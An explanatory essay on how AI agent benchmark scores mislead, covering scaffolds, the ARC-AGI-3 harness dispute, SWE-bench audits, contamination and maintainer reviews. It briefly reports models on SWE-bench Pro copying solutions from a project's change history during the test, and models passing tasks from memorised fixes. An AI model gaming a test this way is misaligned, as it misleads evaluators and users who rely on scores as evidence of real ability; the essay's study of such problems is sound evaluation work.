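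On ALE-Bench, the graded score restored the three tiers, but on MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, it gave only three tiers where pass/fail scoring gave four. Pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders on MLE-bench, and extreme values in some competitions' metrics blurred the differences between the leaders on the graded score. Graded scoring also works only on tasks with a quantity to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a limit, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. For example, a customer's flight is either correctly rebooked or not, so a graded score would need some other measure of quality, such as how long the customer had to wait.

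### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

A benchmark with flawed scores could still be useful if the systems that do better on it usually do better elsewhere. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* makes this case with evidence from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different as possible from ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, while matching its size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies, however, do not carry over well even between similar datasets.

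The essay also gives a reason to doubt that this stability extends to language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every design trained on the same data. Language models train on different text, so one may have had more training relevant to a task than another, much as the planners had been developed using particular problems. The essay suggests giving every model the same training on the task before testing it, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that rankings agree better after such training.

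Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, provides some evidence about rankings of agents, using subsets of the tasks in eight benchmarks to predict the full results. With the best choice of subset, predicted and actual rankings had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96, even for agents whose scaffolds were new to the prediction method. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. In the worst case for rankings, 90% of pairs were in the right order. But the subsets came from the same benchmarks as the full results, so the study doesn't show that rankings hold on a different benchmark, which the ImageNot experiment did show.

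The 90% figure is also weak evidence that a subset orders neighbouring agents correctly. The largest benchmark in the study had 101 agents, which make 5,050 pairs. A subset could swap first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, and still order 99% of the pairs correctly.

Liu and colleagues measured how consistently the tasks in SWE-bench Verified distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.994 across all 134 entries but 0.475 among the top ten. Rankings are therefore well supported when systems are far apart but poorly supported among the leaders, where people are most likely to rely on them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that changing the scaffold can change the order of the models, so rankings are also better supported for complete agents than for the models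 inside them.

In Howe and Dahlman's results, many pairs of planners changed order with the choice of domains, and planner C went from first to joint last when the metric changed from problems solved to plan length. A ranking that is stable on one set of tasks with one metric may therefore not match what a user needs. A ranking also does not show whether the best system is good enough. An airline considering the top agent needs to know how many bookings it will get wrong, and people who argue for rankings concede that absolute figures like this do not carry over from the benchmark.

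## Whether the model or the software around it earned the score

An agent's benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget and the test set-up, though leaderboards usually list it under the model's name alone. If a developer adds a planning step to an agent and its pass rate rises, the cause may be the planning or just the extra attempts that came with it. Rosenbloom raised the same problem in 1990 about architectures and the programmers who used them. With language models, researchers can at least run the same model in several scaffolds and compare the results.

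### Simple retries against elaborate agents

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. By early 2024, several research groups had reported high scores on it with agents that search, reflect on their mistakes or debug their own code. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three of these agents and compared them with much simpler ones.

Each problem describes a function and gives a few example tests. An agent can check its code against the examples before submitting an answer, which is then graded on a separate set of tests. When code fails the examples, an agent called Reflexion writes a comment on what went wrong and tries again. LDB traces the program as it runs to find the fault, and LATS explores several solutions.

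The simple agents use the examples only to decide when to stop. "Retry" runs the model up to five times, stopping when a solution passes. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which makes the output more random. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves up through three others, ending with GPT-4. The table gives averages over five runs, with the cost of attempting all 164 problems.

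| Agent | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB scored highest, but it beat warming by only a sixth of one problem and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-4 alone. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody had shown that reflection or debugging caused the high scores, because the papers proposing these agents did not test simple retries. Cohen and Howe made the same complaint in 1988 and 1990 about papers that credited a program's success to its most interesting component.

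The experiment does not show that elaborate designs are useless. GPT-4 alone failed only about 17 of the problems, which left little room for improvement, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such designs may help on harder tasks. Retrying also depends on example tests, which an airline agent lacks.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

Kapoor and colleagues plot each agent's accuracy against its cost. The best agents form a line along the upper left edge of the plot, called the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, is both cheaper and more accurate. A user can mix two agents by sending a share w of the problems to one and the rest to the other. For warming and escalation,

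cost = 2.45w + 0.27(1 − w)

accuracy = 93.2w + 85.0(1 − w)

With w = 0.76, the mixture costs $1.93, the same as GPT-4 alone, and should solve 91.2% of the problems, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone is therefore not on the frontier, although no single agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate.

The plot is useful even to researchers who don't care about money. If one agent makes fifty calls to a model for every call another makes, its higher score may come from the extra calls and not from its design. To credit the design, researchers have to compare the agent with a simple one that spends as much. Designers can also aim for low cost directly. On HotPotQA, where an agent has to find the Wikipedia passages needed to answer a question, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both short and effective. With GPT-3.5, this cut the running cost by 53% at similar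 accuracy.

Costs also depend on the test set-up. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, the model receives a whole novel and all the questions about it at once. In this set-up, an agent that looked up relevant passages was as accurate as a model that read the entire book, and cost about half as much. Users usually ask one question at a time, which would make looking up passages more than 20 times cheaper than reading the book. Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to report the amount of text processed as well as the dollar cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost.

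Sometimes the scaffold contains part of the answer. The agent STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of six websites, with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written procedures for those particular tasks. For example, one procedure found a person's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This was reasonable because the developers aimed to automate known tasks, but the score is weak evidence of how STeP would do on an unfamiliar site.

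### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its tasks secret to prevent this sort of preparation. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. The agent has a few keys, and in some games it can also select a square. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. In later levels, it has to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves between the agent's turns.

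Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models but does not publish them. A further 55 are for its annual competition. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed.

The metric compares the agent's actions with a person's. On each level that the agent finishes,

level score = (h / a)²

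where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number among the people who finished the level. A cap stops very short solutions from earning much more than 1. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The table applies this to four invented agents.

| Levels finished | Actions compared with a person | Score for the game |
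|---|---|---|
| All five | The same | 100% |
| First three | The same | 40% |
| All five | Twice as many | 25% |
| First only | The same | 6.7% |

An agent that takes many moves to complete the game can score less than one that gets stuck after three levels. ARC Prize designed the metric this way because it defines intelligence as learning efficiently and wants to penalise trying moves at random. But the models are not told how they will be scored. The metric also leaves out the computing an agent does between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. A model whose scaffold lets it write and run programs can therefore test thousands of moves in a simulation of the game without lowering its score.

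When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of four of the 55 semi-private games at a person's pace. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that each game was completed by at least some people. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

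ARC Prize decided against using specially built scaffolds for its official scores, partly because of an early experiment. Researchers it hired built scaffolds around three public games, then tried them on the other public games. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of those other games, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The scaffold seems to have carried over to one unfamiliar game but not the other. This example therefore shows less clearly than *ARC-AGI-3* claims that such scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games.

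### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official scaffold. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures, but one level of the game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions.

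OpenAI ran the public games again, this time keeping the model's reasoning and summarising older messages (which it calls compaction) instead of dropping them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. According to its testing policy, the Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations, such as compaction and preserving private reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from both harnesses on the semi-private games at different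 reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

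The adapter scored higher than the standard set-up at every setting and cost less. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored far higher than the standard set-up did with the most reasoning. On the standard set-up, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard set-up keeps. It could also be partly chance, since ARC Prize does not average its scores over repeated runs.

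OpenAI argues that the standard set-up hides ability the model already has. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a test that discards the reasoning makes the model work out the game again at every move. This fits with the adapter runs using 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process) on games that both set-ups solved. The people who tested the games could also remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down.

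The case for the standard set-up is that deciding what to remember is part of the task. The set-up gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. On this view, the adapter does part of the task that the benchmark is supposed to test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a stronger claim in its headline.

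That headline overstates the case. The adapter provides memory but no knowledge of the games, whereas STeP supplied ready-made web addresses. Even with similar features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%. The adapted score seems the better guide to whether GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. The standard score is more useful to developers whose software discards the model's reasoning, because they may get much worse results than they would expect from the 99.9%.

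Determining how much each part contributed to the score is harder. Bryson and colleagues recommended testing all four combinations when two parts of an agent change, and the published results come close to that. These are the scores at the maximum reasoning setting.

| | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score rises by 85.3 points from the worst combination to the best. The new model adds 49.4 of those points if it is changed before the scaffold and 60.3 if it is changed after, which leaves 35.9 or 25.0 points for the scaffold, respectively. Neither order is more correct, so no single number gives the scaffold's share of the gain. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the top row comes from the public games and the bottom row from the semi-private ones.

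### The scores in November 2026

ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its 100% on the set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, so its 97.72% presumably came from an adapted set-up too. The ranking in the table is therefore reversed on the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads. Neither lead is conclusive, because each comparison rests on 55 games with no repeated runs.

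The table has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not show which set-up produced each score. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a difference of 92 points in eight weeks. With the standard set-up both times, the rise was about 55 points, which is still very large.

Very different systems can also get similar scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but Tufa Labs built its system for this benchmark, while ARC Prize tests commercial models without special preparation. The two also played different sets of secret games. Extra software does not always help. One of the three winners of an earlier ARC Prize milestone award got its best result with all its extra software turned off.

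Scores on the public games are even harder to interpret. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. It takes this as a sign of how much of the model's intelligence goes unused without a scaffold. It presumably ran the test on the public games, since the others are secret. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human players' moves.

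The line between model and scaffold is less clear when the model writes part of the scaffold. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools. But the model made the tools itself during the game, so the tools are also evidence of its ability, unlike STeP's human-written procedures.

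### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can discuss the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% only because ARC Prize published both scores, described both set-ups and gave the costs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with a case where this was not possible. Two reports gave scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified for what seemed to be the same model. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite.

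They then checked twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for language models answering questions or writing short programs. They scored each paper on five kinds of information, giving 1 for each kind the paper or its public code disclosed, 0.5 for partial disclosure, and 0 for none.

| Information | Average for the eight agent papers |
|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark, tasks used and grader | 0.56 |
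| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 |
| Cost of running the agent | 0.00 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 |
| Overall | 0.38 |

None of the eight papers reported the cost of running its agents, so readers cannot plot accuracy against cost. None fully specified the scaffold and environment either. They usually lacked an exact identifier for the software environment, so someone repeating the test later could unknowingly run a different version. The paper on AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, while those on SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20.

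The other four papers averaged 0.66. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers did worse partly because only they had to describe a scaffold. Their figures do not support this, since leaving out that category would lower the agent papers' average slightly, to 0.36. A low score means that readers cannot check how the researchers ran an experiment, not that the experiment was poor.

One person scored every entry in a single pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second scorer might reasonably change two or three of the entries. Changing three of the agent papers' 40 entries by half a point each would move their average by less than 0.04, so the low average does not depend on a few close decisions. The scores for OSWorld and MLE-bench, two of the eight, are less certain because the full papers failed to load and the scorer used their abstracts and public code instead.

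## Code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench

Even when a paper fully describes the model, scaffold and budget, its score can be wrong if the grader marks runs incorrectly. Grading errors are easier to check for in SWE-bench than in most benchmarks, because its tasks come from real software projects whose maintainers can judge whether they would use a change that passed the tests.

### How a project's history becomes a set of tasks

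Many software projects keep their code and a record of past changes in a public repository. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. A developer proposes a fix in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark from these issues and pull requests.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks, selected from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. At least one of the new tests failed when run on the code before the fix and passed when run on the code after it.

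The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the agent's change and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs older tests, typically about 50, to check that the change has not broken anything else. The agent passes only if every test passes. In the first experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

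The developers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular fix, but SWE-bench uses them to grade fixes those developers never saw. The tests may reject a working change because it differs from the original fix (a false fail) or accept a faulty change because they don't check the part that is wrong (a false pass). In 60% of the tasks, only one test checks whether the agent has resolved the issue.

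### Tests that reject working changes

OpenAI suspected that correct solutions were failing the tests, making models look worse than they were, and paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue is that the library ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, so an agent that only made the setting work would fail. The warning must also match the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read.

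Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any developer found a serious fault. They flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. With other faults included, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening removed tasks that were close to impossible.

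The developers rated whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but had only a comment box for reporting tests that would accept wrong ones. "Verified" therefore mostly means that people checked for tests that reject valid solutions.

The screening for SWE-bench Verified did not catch every flawed task. Epoch AI, a research group, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

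In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. For example, the fix for one issue in pylint, a program that checks code, added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, so any solution that calls it something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not mention. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, but the task described only one, and models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

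The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so Epoch AI's estimate was too low even if the other 418 tasks are sound. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are likelier to have tests that reject good work. The audit also could not find many false passes, because o3 would probably have passed a task with overly lenient tests every time, and OpenAI would not have audited it.

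### Models that had seen the answers

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks by ordinary means, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its private reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

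SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, because its issues and fixes are public. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish contamination from changes that satisfy the tests but do not work more generally. A model that remembers the original fix may submit correct code. Outcome validity then holds because the grader is right to pass the code, but task validity fails because the task no longer shows that the model can find a fix.

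Overly strict tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. An engineer who has never seen pylint's fix has little reason to choose the name `get_annotation`, but a model that has memorized the fix can use that name and pass.

To look for contamination in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix, including its line numbers, when given only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

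These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. They do not show how much this raised the scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but does not publish the size of the effect or how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it.

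Jimenez and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in 2023 by comparing how models did on issues resolved before and after the start of that year. When told which files to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones, and they considered such small differences promising. With so few successes, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. It was also made before models could train on the benchmark itself.

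### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, designed a successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), to deal with both problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The company published 731 of the tasks, kept 858 private, and took the other 276 from the private code of start-ups. The original fixes for these tasks average 107 lines, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

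The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. But the code is on the internet, so keeping it out of training data depends on the companies' caution.

To reduce false fails, people added a list of requirements to each task and named any functions the tests would call, which would have solved the problem in the pylint task. They also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The extra detail changes what the benchmark measures, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent no longer has to work out what an unclear request means.

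GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the start-ups' tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. GPT-5's familiarity with the public projects could also explain some of it, and the scores alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. It had questioned models about both benchmarks and found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit of Pro as well. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models may not account for all of that rise, since Deng and colleagues' paper already lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%.

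The audit began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds.

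| Fault | What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the instructions do not mention | False fail |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests require behaviour that the agent could not reasonably infer | False fail |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |

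The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

A model scored 80.3%, or 587 passes, on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are broken, mostly in ways that should cause failures. If the engineers are right about the 249 broken tasks, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the passes must therefore have been on tasks with some other main fault, usually one that should make a good solution fail.

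A model may have been able to pass some of these tasks by guessing the missing detail from the surrounding code. It might also have remembered the fix or looked it up. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's change history. Such copying is a shortcut rather than contamination, because the model finds the answer during the test.

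OpenAI's audit came out after that decision. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a replacement and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, because its own coding agent had scored only 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's index and at least 64 on the other tests. That is a reason to want an outside check of the audit, though the examples OpenAI published for Verified are easy to confirm from the public code.

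### Tests that accept wrong changes

False passes were a known problem before language models wrote code. Wu and colleagues trace the problem back more than a decade, to programs that repaired bugs by trying many small changes until the tests passed. Other researchers re-examined the repairs and found that some passed the tests but broke the software's functions. In one early set-up, the repaired program helped to check its own test results.

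In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false passes on SWE-bench Verified by writing better tests. They gave GPT-5 each issue with its original fix and asked for tests of unusual cases. The model then loosened any test that only the original fix was likely to pass. Next, they traced which lines of code the fix affected or depended on, and had the model write tests for those lines that no test had yet run.

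A test can run a line without detecting an error in it, so they added another stage. The model wrote faulty versions of the original fix that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. Three language models voted on whether each version was faulty. With the tests from the earlier stages, at least one previously accepted change failed on 198 of the 500 tasks. Adding the tests from the last stage raised this to 251.

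Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 changes that had passed the original ones, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

In one task, the agent had to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The program accepts only text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five changes left out the conversion and still passed, but they failed when the new test used a number as the password.

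The count of wrong changes depends on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks, where the tests required something specific to the original fix. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of good changes that the tests rejected. Leaving out those 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected changes, or about 15%.

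They also examined 100 of the rejected changes and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that missed some cases. The rest had narrower errors, such as the wrong type of data. The same team wrote the tests and judged the changes, so an independent review would make the estimate more convincing.

Deciding what the task required is a harder problem. The issue about database passwords, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention passwords that are numbers. One could call the new test a check on ordinary careful programming, or a test for something the instructions left out, which is what OpenAI's auditors objected to. Stricter tests reduce false passes but can add false fails, and where the issue is vague, people may disagree about whether a given result is a false pass or a false fail.

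Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. Agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 points on Verified, so the tests for Pro's harder tasks were no better. The drop across all of Pro would be smaller, because a score cannot fall on a task that no agent had passed. Even so, the result suggests that false passes are more common on Pro than OpenAI's audit implies. OpenAI's pipeline found low-coverage tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, but its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are a poor place to look for false passes.

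### Changes that maintainers would not merge

Better tests still check only what a program does, but maintainers also care whether the code is easy to read and follows the project's conventions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and published the results on 10 March 2026.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. They either accepted each change or asked for more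 work and gave a main reason.

Reviewers are not always consistent, and one maintainer may reject what another would accept. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68

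If the maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of tasks, and human changes on 68%, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. A score of 100% would mean they accepted the model's changes as often as the human ones. The benchmark's own score needs no adjustment, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. For example, if a model passes the tests on 56% of tasks and the maintainers accept its changes on 21%, its adjusted score is 31%, which is 25 points below its benchmark score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency.

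The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% is about 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted score from about 42% to 62%. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised fixes that their own projects had merged, which would raise the human acceptance rate and make the models look worse.

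The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is hard to know whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

### Why the maintainers rejected changes

The maintainers sorted most of their rejections into three groups. Some changes did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and others worked but were badly written, for example too long or not in the project's style. The first two groups are evidence of false passes, consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that the tests miss real errors. The third group does not show that the grading was wrong, since SWE-bench is meant to check only whether the code works.

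Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed from model to model. They accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. They accepted hardly more from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 passed them and was rejected only for its style, which would raise the pass rate a lot but the acceptance rate hardly at all. By the maintainers' standards, GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

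METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks and found only one task where a valid change had failed, but it had not chosen the 31 at random. OpenAI's audit suggests that such tasks are more common. If so, the maintainers would have accepted more of the models' work, and the true gap would be somewhat smaller.

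METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are unreliable because most tasks in the benchmark are short and their times are rough estimates, but METR is confident that the tests give a much longer horizon than the maintainers' judgments do.

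METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises the work after getting comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The reviewers, too, worked without their usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which real contributors often have to supply.

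### Whether newer models do better

METR's evidence about progress is much weaker than its evidence about the gap. Adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, however, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the benchmark score.

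The blog Entropic Thoughts fitted several curves to the same data and found that a flat line predicted the acceptance rates better than a rising one. It concluded that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. In the forum thread *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reply to the post points out that METR's sample switches between companies and between larger and smaller models, which could hide an improvement.

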